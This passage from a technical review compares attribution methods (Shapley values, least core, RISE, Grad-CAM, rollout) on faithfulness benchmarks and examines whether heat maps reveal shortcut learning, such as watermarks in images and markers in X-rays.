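*Seeing Through Distractions* (Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera, 2026) keeps the value function but replaces Shapley's rule with the least core, another rule from game theory. The least core dates from 1979, and Yan and Procaccia recommended it for machine learning in 2021. The paper applies it to what it calls contextual distractors, parts of an image that lower the score of the correct class once the rest of the image is visible.

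The least core starts from the idea that no group of features should receive less in total than it could produce alone. This is often impossible, so the rule allows every group a shortfall of up to ε and makes ε as small as it can be. Formally, it looks for scores x_i that minimise ε subject to

Σ_i x_i = v(all features), and Σ_{i in S} x_i ≥ v(S) − ε for every set S

Here v is measured so that the empty image has a value of 0. Suppose a picture consists of a cat's head, its body and a red marker, and the logit for "cat" is as follows:

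| Visible parts | Without the marker | With the marker |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 0 | 1 |
| Head or body alone | 3 | 4 |
| Head and body | 9 | 8 |

The marker adds 1 when it comes first or second and subtracts 1 when it comes last, so its Shapley value is (1 + 1 − 1)/3, or 0.33. In the least core, the marker must receive at least 1 − ε, and the head and body together at least 9 − ε. There are only 8 units to distribute, so ε cannot be smaller than 1. The marker then gets 0, and the head and body get all 8. Any credit for the marker would reduce the share of the head and body, which score higher without it.

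Nagarajan and colleagues prove that a distractor's Shapley value exceeds its least-core score if its average effect declines enough, relative to ε, as more of the image appears. They found this gap for most images in a test with artificial markers, and also in ordinary photographs. In a picture of a stove, adding the fire to a largely visible scene lowered the logit for "stove" from 9.00 to 7.80, but the Shapley values of the fire's patches added up to 3.60, compared with 0.85 for the least core. For a flag on a flagpole, the totals were 3.76 and 1.77.

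Nagarajan and colleagues kept only regions that helped in weak contexts and hurt in strong ones, so the photographs show that the effect occurs but not how common it is. They also explained the logit of a single class, which can fall without the probability falling. The method also needs a constraint for every subset of the features, so they had to solve the problem on a sample of subsets. Many sets of scores can satisfy the constraints equally well. In the cat example, the head can receive anything from 3 to 5, and the body gets the rest of the 8.

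Shapley's rule gives the fire a high score because the fire helps when little else is visible, and an average over contexts should count that. A lower score for the marker is not obviously an improvement for an auditor looking for shortcuts, since it makes the marker easier to overlook. Nagarajan and colleagues present the least core as complementary to Shapley values. They suggest computing both scores and treating a large gap between them as a possible sign of a shortcut, which avoids this problem.

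## Comparisons of the three families on the same models

A proof can show that a method fails on some possible model, but to find out which method works best on the models people use, researchers have to run several on the same network and score the results. Nobody knows the true importance of each feature in a working network, so every score relies on a substitute for it, and the choice of substitute can change which method scores best.

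### How researchers score faithfulness

The most common test is deletion. The tester removes features from the input in order, starting with the one the method ranked highest, and records the model's probability for the predicted class after each step. If the top-ranked features matter, the probability falls quickly. The deletion AUC is the area under the curve of probability against features removed, and lower is better. It is unrelated to the AUC that measures a classifier's accuracy. Insertion starts from an empty input and adds features in the same order, so a higher area is better.

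In the earlier X-ray example, the probability of pneumonia was 0.80 with the whole image, 0.50 with only the corner, 0.30 with only the rest and 0.10 with neither. A method that ranks the corner first produces the deletion curve 0.80, 0.30, 0.10, which has an area of 0.375. Ranking the rest of the image first gives 0.80, 0.50, 0.10 and an area of 0.475. A smaller area is better for deletion, so the method that ranks the corner first scores better. It also scores better on insertion, where a larger area is better, with 0.475 against 0.375.

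Both tests use only the ranking of the features. To test the sizes of the scores, researchers remove random groups of features, add up the scores in each group, and calculate how well the totals correlate with the resulting drop in the model's output.

All these tests run the model on incomplete inputs, so the probability may fall because the image looks strange and not because evidence is missing. Hooker and colleagues (2019) proposed a remedy called ROAR ("remove and retrain") in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They removed the top-ranked pixels from all the training and test images, trained a new network on what was left, and measured how far its accuracy fell. The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking. Only SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did better. Both combine gradients from many noisy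 copies of an image, SmoothGrad-Squared by averaging their squares and VarGrad by taking their variance.

Retraining introduces two problems. The new network can learn from the shape of the removed region, since a gap shaped like a dog is still evidence of a dog. It can also switch to evidence that the original network did not use. If a pneumonia classifier relied only on the hospital's metal token, a network retrained without the token could identify the hospital from other parts of the X-ray. Its accuracy would barely fall, so an explanation that correctly highlighted the token would get a poor score.

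Researchers can check a score more directly by changing one thing, such as a single word or an internal feature, and comparing the measured effect with its score. This avoids ranking hundreds of pixels, but it tests only the changes that someone thought to make.

### Why removal tests may favour removal methods

Deletion and insertion tests measure how a model's output changes when parts of the input are missing. Removal methods compute their scores in the same way, which gives them an advantage over gradient and attention methods on these tests. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced both tests and the removal method RISE in the same 2018 paper.

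The overlap is even closer for Shapley values. KernelSHAP fits scores whose sums best predict the model's output for random groups of features. The correlation test measures almost the same thing, but weights the group sizes differently.

An explanation method that removes pixels by blacking them out has an advantage on a test that does the same, and may lose it on a test that blurs them. A removal method's win on a removal test is therefore weaker evidence than a win on an independent test, though this may not matter to an auditor who wants to know what happens when part of an image is missing.

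### ViT Shapley on three image collections

In 2022, Covert and colleagues compared ViT Shapley, their trained network for predicting Shapley values, with attention methods, gradient methods and other removal methods. They used vision transformers for three image datasets: ImageNette (photographs in ten classes), MURA (bone X-rays, normal or abnormal) and Pets (37 breeds of cat and dog). The table gives insertion and deletion scores for the correct class.

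| Method | ImageNette insertion | ImageNette deletion | MURA insertion | MURA deletion | Pets insertion | Pets deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | 0.962 | 0.793 | 0.890 | 0.592 | 0.876 | 0.494 |
| Attention rollout | 0.938 | 0.880 | 0.845 | 0.692 | 0.837 | 0.672 |
| Plain gradient | 0.950 | 0.808 | 0.890 | 0.537 | 0.876 | 0.519 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.967 | 0.930 | 0.897 | 0.796 | 0.899 | 0.802 |
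| SmoothGrad | 0.947 | 0.942 | 0.870 | 0.813 | 0.840 | 0.834 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.914 | 0.937 | 0.899 | 0.681 | 0.837 | 0.717 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.967 | 0.779 | 0.900 | 0.551 | 0.890 | 0.466 |
| Occlusion | 0.969 | 0.917 | 0.926 | 0.694 | 0.936 | 0.653 |
| RISE | 0.977 | 0.860 | 0.957 | 0.573 | 0.946 | 0.505 |
| ViT Shapley | 0.985 | 0.691 | 0.971 | 0.307 | 0.945 | 0.388 |
| Random order | 0.951 | 0.951 | 0.849 | 0.847 | 0.848 | 0.845 |

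ViT Shapley had the best deletion score on all three collections and the best insertion score on two; on the third, Pets, it tied with RISE for insertion. Its lead was largest on the bone X-rays, where its deletion score was 0.307, compared with 0.537 for the plain gradient, the next best method. ViT Shapley also came first on ImageNette with transformers of four sizes. However, it only approximates Shapley values. On a sample of 100 photographs, slow but fully converged KernelSHAP estimates did better, with a deletion score of 0.589.

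These tests gave ViT Shapley an advantage because they scored every method with the same fine-tuned classifier that defined the Shapley values. That classifier hid patches by masking attention, while RISE and occlusion hid them by setting their pixels to zero. This difference may explain some of the gap between ViT Shapley and the other removal methods.

Implementation details also affected the scores. The SmoothGrad scores in the table come from gradients with respect to the transformer's internal representation of each patch. When Covert and colleagues used gradients with respect to the pixels instead, SmoothGrad's deletion score on ImageNette improved from 0.942, close to random, to 0.779, as good as relevance propagation.

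The correlation test separated the methods less clearly. ViT Shapley scored 0.711 on ImageNette, but most of the others scored about 0.70, including rollout, whose insertion score was worse than random. A likely reason is that most of these methods give only positive scores. If every patch had the same positive score, the total for a group would depend only on how many patches it had, and the model's output tends to fall as more patches are removed. A method could therefore do well on this test without identifying which patches matter.

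The results for the wrong classes fit this explanation. Removing patches tends to raise the probability of a class that is not in the picture. For these classes, the correlations of most methods dropped to about −0.68, while ViT Shapley's was 0.672. Its insertion score was 0.093, compared with 0.023 for RISE and 0.005 for a random order. The two attention methods could not be compared here because they give one map for all classes. Explanations for wrong classes matter in a medical audit, where someone may ask what evidence of disease a model found in a scan it called normal. On bone X-rays the model had called normal, the insertion score for "abnormal" was 0.580 for ViT Shapley, 0.406 for RISE and 0.169 for a random order.

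Covert and colleagues also ran a version of ROAR on ImageNette. When they retrained the classifier on images without the top-ranked patches, several other methods lowered its accuracy more than ViT Shapley did. They suspected that the positions of the missing patches revealed the object. When they retrained without giving the network the patch positions, ViT Shapley lowered accuracy fastest for small numbers of patches. This result supports their explanation, but it also shows that a small change to the test can change which method performs best.

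### Four architectures on silicon wafers

Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, tested whether an explanation is more faithful when it comes directly from the parts of the network that produce the decision. They used 64-pixel-wide images of silicon wafers that show which chips failed. The networks sort these images into nine classes, such as a ring of failures at the edge or no pattern at all.

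Two of the study's four networks, DenseNet121 and a ResNet18 with added attention blocks, were convolutional. The other two were transformers. ViT-Tiny is a standard vision transformer in which every patch can attend to every other. Swin-Tiny attends within small windows and ends in a coarse grid of features, much like a convolutional network. Rollout needs a summary position, which only ViT-Tiny has, so the study used rollout for ViT-Tiny and Grad-CAM for the others. It also used RISE on all four.

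RISE needs only queries. It covers the image with a random mask, runs the model, and repeats this many times. Jia and colleagues used 4,000 masks per image, each made from an 8 by 8 grid whose cells had an even chance of being visible. A pixel's score is the average of the model's outputs, each multiplied by the pixel's visibility under that mask:

RISE_i = (1/N) × Σ_n f(x with mask n) × M_n,i

Here N is the number of masks, and M_n,i is 1 if mask n leaves pixel i visible, 0 if it hides the pixel, and between 0 and 1 at the softened edges of the cells.

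In the X-ray example, the corner is visible in two of the four possible masks, with outputs of 0.50 and 0.80, so its RISE score is (0.50 + 0.80)/4 = 0.325. The rest of the image gets (0.30 + 0.80)/4 = 0.275. The Shapley values were 0.45 and 0.25, which rank the two features in the same order. Unlike Shapley values, RISE would give a positive score even to a feature that never affected the output.

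The table gives deletion AUC. The second column averages three training runs, and the other two come from one run per network.

| Network and matched method | Matched method, pixels set to zero | RISE, pixels set to zero | Matched method, pixels blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, rollout | 0.211 | 0.093 | 0.693 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.432 | 0.096 | 0.700 |
| ResNet18, Grad-CAM | 0.495 | 0.091 | 0.559 |
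| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.525 | 0.130 | 0.681 |

ViT-Tiny was the least accurate classifier, but its explanations were by far the most faithful when judged by the matched methods with pixels set to zero. The result held when Jia and colleagues used only the 140 wafers that all four networks classified correctly, so ViT-Tiny's errors do not explain it.

With RISE, the differences between the networks almost disappeared. Jia and colleagues concluded that the gap came from the explanation methods, not from what the networks had learned. On the two convolutional networks, Grad-CAM did about as well as a random order (0.486 against 0.498, and 0.544 against 0.508), and for ResNet18 it highlighted almost the same corner of every wafer. The small images put it at a disadvantage. Swin-Tiny's final grid, for example, is only two by two at this size, so Grad-CAM could do little more than pick a quarter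 of the wafer.

A fairer comparison uses a single network. On ViT-Tiny, Grad-CAM scored 0.492, last-layer attention 0.367 and rollout 0.211. Rollout's lower score indicates that tracing attention through all the layers helped, but in tests by Covert and colleagues, last-layer attention beat rollout on all three datasets.

Blurring the removed pixels instead of setting them to zero moved the two convolutional networks ahead of the two transformers, although the order within each pair stayed the same. Jia and colleagues think zero is the better choice for wafers because it is the value of the empty background, while a blurred cluster of failures may still be visible to the network. They may be right, but rollout's lead depended on that choice. RISE also hides pixels by setting them to zero, and Jia and colleagues did not repeat its test with blurring, so its scores of about 0.1 may depend on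 the choice too.

They then ran the same methods on MVTec AD, a collection of photographs of manufactured objects with and without defects. Each network was pretrained on ordinary photographs, then trained once on MVTec AD.

| Network and matched method | Matched method, deletion | RISE, deletion | Matched method, insertion | RISE, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Grad-CAM | 0.413 | 0.886 | 0.846 | 0.905 |
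| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.509 | 0.709 | 0.909 | 0.927 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.671 | 0.938 | 0.944 | 0.937 |
| ViT-Tiny, rollout | 0.770 | 0.656 | 0.855 | 0.792 |

On the deletion metric, Grad-CAM now beat RISE on all three networks where Jia and colleagues used it, and rollout went from the best matched method to the worst. On insertion, however, RISE was ahead on ResNet18 and Swin-Tiny. Finer masks did not consistently improve RISE's deletion scores. Jia and colleagues suggest that the earlier training may have left the four networks with less similar features, but their data can't establish the cause.

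Rollout's maps overlapped most with the true defects but had the worst deletion score, so by that test they were a poor guide to what the network used. Their overlap with the defects, which measures plausibility, might well have led a factory engineer to prefer them.

### Natural and medical images

*A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, by Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, covered more methods and more kinds of image. It tested 11 methods on three networks, using 5,000 ordinary photographs and ten collections of medical images, including CT slices, skin lesions and ultrasound. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network. ViT-Base and CLIP are transformers with the same basic design, but ViT-Base learned to classify images, while CLIP learned to match them with captions.

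They ranked the methods on six measures, including insertion, deletion and how much a map changes when the image changes slightly, and averaged the ranks. Occlusion was the only method they tested that needs only queries to the model. They tested no attention or Shapley methods.

| Overall position | ResNet-50 | ViT-Base | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | First | Second from last | Seventh |
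| Grad-CAM | Fourth | First | Second |
| Occlusion | Third | Fifth | First |

The best method also changed with the type of image. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM had the best average rank for photographs (2.67) and the worst for CT slices (7.78). Kowsar and colleagues conclude that auditors should choose a method based on both the architecture and the type of image. But the best method differed between ViT-Base and CLIP, which share an architecture, so knowing the architecture is not enough to choose a method.

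An overall ranking can obscure large differences on individual metrics. On ResNet-50, occlusion got a perfect stability score but only 0.248 for insertion, compared with 0.630 for Grad-CAM. Ranking the two methods on faithfulness alone would change their order. Kowsar and colleagues also used only images that the networks classified correctly, whereas auditors often need to explain mistakes.

Their result for Grad-CAM on transformers conflicts with the other two studies. They found that it had the highest insertion score of any method on ViT-Base, but Covert and colleagues found its insertion score on ImageNette worse than random, and Jia and colleagues found that it did no better than random on ViT-Tiny. The three teams used different patch sizes, images and removal rules, so we can't tell which of these accounts for the disagreement. A claim such as "Grad-CAM works on transformers" therefore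 needs to include the details of the test.

### Translation and sentiment models

Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, tested attribution maps without removing any of the input. They applied eight methods to two large translation models and gave the resulting maps to a smaller model as it learned to translate. A map that captures which source words matter for each translated word should help the smaller model. They trained this model on 220,000 sentence pairs for each of three languages and measured the improvement in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a reference translation.

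With maps from the Marian-MT model, attention, a gradient method applied to a late layer, and value zeroing helped most. Value zeroing sets one token's value vector to zero and measures how much the other tokens' vectors change. The largest gains were 20.0 points for German, 28.8 for French and 27.9 for Arabic. GradientSHAP, which approximates Shapley values by averaging gradients at random points between a baseline and the input, helped least of the gradient methods. With maps from the larger mBART model, value zeroing was always the most useful method. Attention maps for German made the translations worse in three of the four ways Nourbakhsh and colleagues fed them in.

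These gains are weak evidence of faithfulness. Nourbakhsh and colleagues computed the maps with the reference translation visible, so a map can give the smaller model information about the answer. They also fed the maps into the smaller model's attention layers, which suit attention maps. In a further experiment, the maps that helped most were those that another transformer could most easily learn to reproduce. GradientSHAP's poor result also doesn't show that removal-based Shapley values would perform poorly, because the study did not include any.

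Kancharla (2026), in *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models*, compared all three families on one film-review classifier, a small relative of BERT. Integrated Gradients highlighted words such as "wonderful" and gave steady results. Rollout often highlighted punctuation and the summary position. KernelSHAP was slower, and its scores changed with the background data and from run to run. Kancharla judged the maps by eye, which tests plausibility and is weak evidence about faithfulness. The word-masking tests by Eggen and colleagues are better evidence, and in those tests SHAP did much better than plain attention.

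### Checks against direct intervention

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) scored internal features of the language model GPT-2 Small instead of words. They obtained these features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a long list of numbers, most of them zero. Many of the features correspond to recognisable concepts. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to judge the sentiment of film reviews from these features, then used SHAP and two gradient methods to explain the probes. To measure a feature's real effect, they increased its value inside GPT-2 and recorded the change in the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful".

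The three methods agreed moderately to strongly with one another for the probe with a hidden layer, with rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. Their correlations with the size of the measured effects were much lower: 0.279 for SHAP, 0.278 for Integrated Gradients, and 0.197 for gradient times input, which was not statistically significant. None of the three predicted whether raising a feature would push GPT-2 towards "wonderful" or towards "awful". Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between methods is not evidence that any of them is right.

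They also edited sentences so that they knew where the sentiment had changed. When they added a clause with a clear sentiment, SHAP ranked an affected feature above an unaffected one 79% of the time. When they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word, the figure was 52%, close to chance. They suspect that a deletion changes many features slightly, so no single one stands out.

The poor match comes partly from the design, because the scores explain the probe while the interventions change GPT-2. The probe may rely on information that GPT-2 does not use to predict the next word, so SHAP could be entirely faithful to the probe and still fail this test. An auditor who explains a simple stand-in for a model takes the same risk. SHAP and Integrated Gradients nearly tied, which does not support the idea that Shapley values are more faithful, though both methods used the probe's internals here.

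All of these tests concern a single output. In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents, which take many steps to complete a task such as changing an airline booking. SHAP and LIME ranked features consistently on an ordinary classification task. For agents, they could show which kinds of behaviour were associated with success across many runs, but not what went wrong in a particular run. Reviewing each run's log against a checklist did identify such faults. For example, losing track of the state of the task was 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones.

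### One method for every model, or a method for each

Eggen and colleagues argue that a good explanation should use the mechanisms known to be central to an architecture, which for a transformer means attention. Jia and colleagues make a related case for matching the method to the architecture, though they do not claim that a matched method is always best. Their strongest evidence is that rollout did far better than Grad-CAM on the same ViT-Tiny. Deletion scores on photographs of defects also support matching, since Grad-CAM beat RISE on every network that ends in a grid of features. Matched methods can also be much faster. Covert and colleagues measured about 11 milliseconds per image for rollout and more than eight seconds for RISE.

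The architecture did not reliably predict which method would work. Of the matched methods, rollout on ViT-Tiny scored best on wafers and worst on manufactured objects, and the best method for CLIP differed from the best for ViT-Base. Someone who matches the method to the architecture still has to test it on the specific model and images.

Matching the method to the model also makes models harder to compare. On the wafers, most of the difference between the matched scores for ViT-Tiny and DenseNet121 came from comparing rollout with Grad-CAM, since RISE gave the two models 0.093 and 0.130. An auditor who saw only the matched scores might conclude instead that ViT-Tiny relies on a few clear pixels and DenseNet121 does not. The wafer result is the best evidence for using one method on every model, and occlusion also supports this by ranking in the top half on all three of Kowsar and colleagues'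 networks. But a method used on every model can still perform poorly. On the manufactured objects, RISE's deletion scores ranged from 0.656 to 0.938, so differences between its maps would partly have reflected RISE's failures.

The evidence for using Shapley values as the common method is more limited than their reputation suggests. Covert and colleagues' results are strong, but they cover only vision transformers and come from tests that measure something close to what Shapley values measure. The two studies that compared convolutional networks with transformers, by Jia and colleagues and by Kowsar and colleagues, did not include a Shapley method.

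## Whether the methods reveal reliance on shortcuts

An auditor usually cares more about whether a method would expose a model that relies on a hospital marker than about the method's average score on deletion tests. In two well-known cases, heat maps led researchers to shortcuts of this kind, and the researchers also edited the images to check the finding.

### Two discoveries and how researchers confirmed them

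Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared a deep convolutional network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that turns small patches of the image into statistics and feeds them to a linear model. On PASCAL VOC 2007, which contains 9,963 photographs of 20 kinds of object, the two recognised horses almost equally well, with average precision of 81.6% and 80.5%.

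Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) produced very different heat maps for the deep network and the Fisher vector model. For one picture of a horse, the deep network's map highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector model's map highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a photographer's copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. Researchers had used the collection as a benchmark for years, apparently without anyone noticing the tags.

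When Lapuschkin's team edited the watermark out of a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the watermark onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the classifier detected a horse. Removing the watermark made almost no difference to the deep network, so the most famous shortcut found with a heat map was not in a deep network. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) later found that heat maps of a deep network trained to flag unusual images highlighted the same watermarks.

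The deep network in the 2019 study relied on a different shortcut, which people missed when they looked through heat maps for all 20 classes. Lapuschkin and colleagues found it with a procedure called SpRAy, which shrinks all the heat maps for a class to the same size and groups similar ones, so a person can inspect a few groups instead of thousands of maps. The maps for aeroplanes fell into distinct groups, and those in one group mainly highlighted the borders of the image. Software had padded the photographs to make them square, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue sky. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

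The second case is the detection of COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way as several published systems. The positive images came from one online collection and the negative ones from the NIH, so any consistent difference between the two sources predicted the label. The team computed heat maps with Expected Gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baseline images. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also often highlighted arrows, the edges of the image and the letters marking the patient's left or right side.

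DeGrave and colleagues then swapped the letters between a positive and a negative X-ray. The swap lowered the positive image's log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the predicted probabilities of COVID-19 and no COVID-19, by 5.63, which cut the odds of disease by a factor of about 280. It raised the negative image's log-odds by 13.85, which increased the odds by a factor of about a million. As a control, the team swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's output as much as the letters did, and only four raised the negative image's output more. In a similar test, moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the picture, where they usually appeared in positive images, raised the odds by a factor of about 700.

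Other evidence also suggested that the networks relied on shortcuts. They lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in Spain. The team also trained a generative adversarial network, a system that learns to produce realistic images, to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones and back. It altered the lungs in medically sensible ways, but also often added or removed the letters and changed the image borders.

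Testing at a new hospital would not have been enough to rule out shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks can recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals too. If either is related to the disease at both the training hospital and the new one, a model that relies on it can pass the test.

### Planted shortcuts

Successes like these don't show how often heat maps miss a shortcut, because researchers rarely report the misses. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) therefore trained networks with shortcuts they had planted. The networks were trained to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, assess knee X-rays and identify dog breeds.

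The researchers added one of three signals to the training images of a single class. Two of the signals, a hospital tag and vertical stripes, were easy to see. The third was a slight blur of the background. To check whether a network had learned the shortcut, they took images that it did not assign to the chosen class, added the signal, and measured the share that it then assigned to that class. They called a network "spurious" if this share was above 85%, and "normal" if it was below 10% for every signal and class.

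The study tested four gradient methods and two methods that do not score pixels, TCAV and influence functions. TCAV starts from examples of a concept the user chooses, such as images with a tag. It finds the direction in the network's internal activations that corresponds to the concept and measures how sensitive the output is to movement in that direction. Influence functions rank the training images by their effect on a prediction. The study did not test Shapley values or any other removal method.

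The team used the structural similarity index to compare each heat map from the gradient methods with an ideal map that highlights only the planted signal. The table gives the results for images that contain the tag. The similarity should be high for networks that rely on the tag and low for normal ones.

| Method | Hands, relies on tag | Hands, normal | Knees, relies on tag | Knees, normal | Dogs, relies on tag | Dogs, normal |
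|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but they also highlighted it considerably when the network did not. For dogs, the plain gradient matched the ideal map slightly better on the normal network than on the one with the shortcut. Guided backpropagation scored highest on networks that relied on the tag, but it also scored high on normal networks. Results for the stripes were similar, and no gradient method reliably revealed the blur.

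Adebayo and colleagues also simulated an auditor who does not know about the shortcut and sees only ordinary images without it. They compared the heat maps of networks that had learned the shortcut with those of normal networks, and concluded that the auditor would not discover the tag or the stripes from the maps. TCAV could detect both when the user tested for them, and gave fewer false alarms than the gradient methods, but it was less reliable for the blur. If the user tested only other concepts, its results for the two kinds of network were statistically indistinguishable. Influence functions helped only if the user already suspected the signal and chose a test image that contained it.

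In a separate experiment, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For models that relied on a shortcut, the median rating was 4 without explanations. Among participants who had not been warned about shortcuts, it was 3 with SmoothGrad, TCAV or influence functions, so explanations made people more cautious but not enough to reject the models. Among those who had been warned, the median was 2 with TCAV but still 3 with the other two methods, so even people who knew what to look for did not reliably reject a faulty model based on SmoothGrad maps.

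### Evidence that people cannot see

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied that the similarity measures in that work were hard to interpret. They made artificial heat maps for a network that relies on a stripe. One set highlighted exactly what it should, and another was random noise. On the measure for known shortcuts, the ideal maps scored 1.000 and the noise scored 0.965, so a high score did not show that a map contained useful information.

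The Explainer Divergence Score uses a classifier in place of an auditor to test whether explanations reveal a network's reliance on a planted shortcut. For each shortcut, the researchers who proposed the score trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They trained the classifier to tell the two kinds apart using explanations from 70 networks of each, then tested it on the remaining 30 of each. The score is the classifier's accuracy, and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

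The shortcuts were a small square, a stripe, and noise over the whole image. The scores with Integrated Gradients heat maps ranged from 0.72 to 0.83 on simple drawings of shapes and from 0.99 to 1.00 on pictures of three-dimensional objects. On the second dataset, the classifier was right at least 98% of the time even for images that did not contain the shortcut and belonged to an unrelated class. People could see no obvious sign of the shortcut in those maps.

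Heat maps can therefore contain evidence that a person would miss. But although nobody described the shortcut to the classifier, it was trained on explanations from 70 networks with that same shortcut, which an auditor would not have. The results come from small artificial images and don't show that a classifier trained on one shortcut would detect a different one. Cardozo and colleagues see them as a reason to develop better ways of extracting the evidence.

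### Conspicuous features get high scores

False alarms on normal networks suggest that a tag might score highly only because it stands out. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues tested this in *Feature salience* (2026) with 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. They made three versions of the training data. In the confounded version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In the balanced version, half of each did, so the watermark didn't help predict the animal. The third version had no watermarks.

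Twenty-five convolutional networks were trained on each version of the data. The networks trained on confounded data clearly used the watermark. Their average AUC was 0.92 on images with the same confound but only 0.79 when the watermark was equally common among cats and dogs. Networks trained on balanced data scored 0.89 on both sets of images.

The team then applied Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP, two versions of LRP, and deconvolution, an older method related to guided backpropagation, to the same test images with and without the watermark. They divided the average importance of the pixels in the watermarked area by the average for the whole image. This ratio was about 1 without the watermark and about 2 with it, for all three kinds of network. Whether the image had a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method, while whether the network had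 learned from confounded or balanced data explained only 2% to 3%. The ratio was highest for networks that had never seen a watermark in training.

Reversing the brightness encoding, so that dark pixels have high numbers, changed many of these results, although the pictures looked the same and networks trained on them were about as accurate as before. For Gradient SHAP and one version of LRP, adding the watermark now lowered the importance of the area. This is probably because such methods depend on each pixel's numerical value, or on its distance from a baseline, so they give higher scores to whatever the encoding represents with large numbers. Deconvolution and the other version of LRP still gave the watermark a high score, which suggests that they respond more to its sharp edges.

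Clark and colleagues argue that earlier successes, including the horse watermark, may have looked convincing because the feature was both conspicuous and informative. This is a good reason not to rely on the heat map in that case, but there is still evidence that the model used the watermark, since removing and adding it changed the prediction. Conspicuousness probably doesn't fully explain the heat map either, because the deep network's map of the same picture did not highlight the watermark. That comparison is imperfect, since the 2019 team used different LRP rules for the two models.

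The 2026 experiment used only one network design and default settings, and it ignored the signs of the scores. The signs might have helped to separate the networks, since a watermark that works as a shortcut should push the output towards "dog". A network trained on balanced data may also use the watermarked pixels legitimately, because it has to discount the watermark to recognise the animal underneath. In that case, a high score correctly shows that the pixels affect the output, but an auditor would be wrong to treat it as evidence of a shortcut. Gradient SHAP's poor result also does not show how Shapley values would perform if an auditor removed the whole watermark as one feature.

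### Testing whole datasets and named concepts

Some shortcuts, such as a difference in sharpness over the whole image, have no particular location, so a heat map has no obvious way to display them. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes "detectives", networks that are each trained to detect one kind of shortcut in a dataset. If a detective can tell positive cases from negative ones, the dataset contains that shortcut. Detectives detected differences in sharpness and contrast between the positive and negative X-rays in COVIDx, a public COVID-19 collection, but none in three collections that medical professionals had curated. Because a detective tests the dataset and not the model being audited, it can show only that a model could have learned the shortcut.

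*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) introduced OSCAR, which tests a trained model for reliance on a named attribute such as sex. It compares three models: the one under audit, one trained for the same task on balanced data, and one trained to predict the attribute. For each model, OSCAR divides the heat maps into regions, ranks the regions by average importance, and combines the rankings across all test images.

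The auditor then checks whether the audited model differs from the balanced model in the same way as the attribute model does. Suppose the attribute model predicts sex, and a region ranks tenth for the balanced model, third for the audited model and second for the attribute model. If many regions follow this pattern, the partial correlation, which measures the similarity between the audited and attribute models' rankings that the balanced model's ranking does not explain, will be close to 1. Because the rankings for all three models come from the same images, this comparison should cancel some of the effect of conspicuous features.

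In one test, Achara and colleagues trained networks on X-rays in which nearly all the patients with fluid around the lungs were women and nearly all the others were men. The partial correlations ranged from 0.76 to 0.92, depending on the network and the size of the regions, and fell towards zero as the team added more women without fluid and men with it to the training data. But a simple classifier could predict a patient's sex from a network's internal activations about equally well whether the training data were biased (AUC 0.92) or balanced (0.91). A model can therefore contain information about sex without relying on it for the diagnosis.

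OSCAR can use heat maps from any attribution method, but the auditor has to train two additional models, know each patient's sex, and have images that line up with one another. Its correlations are also only indirect evidence of reliance on a shortcut, because they show that two models emphasise similar regions, and those regions may be legitimately relevant to both models' tasks.

*Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026) describes a form of occlusion that scores named concepts instead of pixels and needs only queries to the model. The user names a concept, such as "smiling". A separate model that links text and images finds the 50 pictures that match it best and locates the concept in each one. The software hides those parts of the pictures, runs the audited model again, and averages the change in its output.

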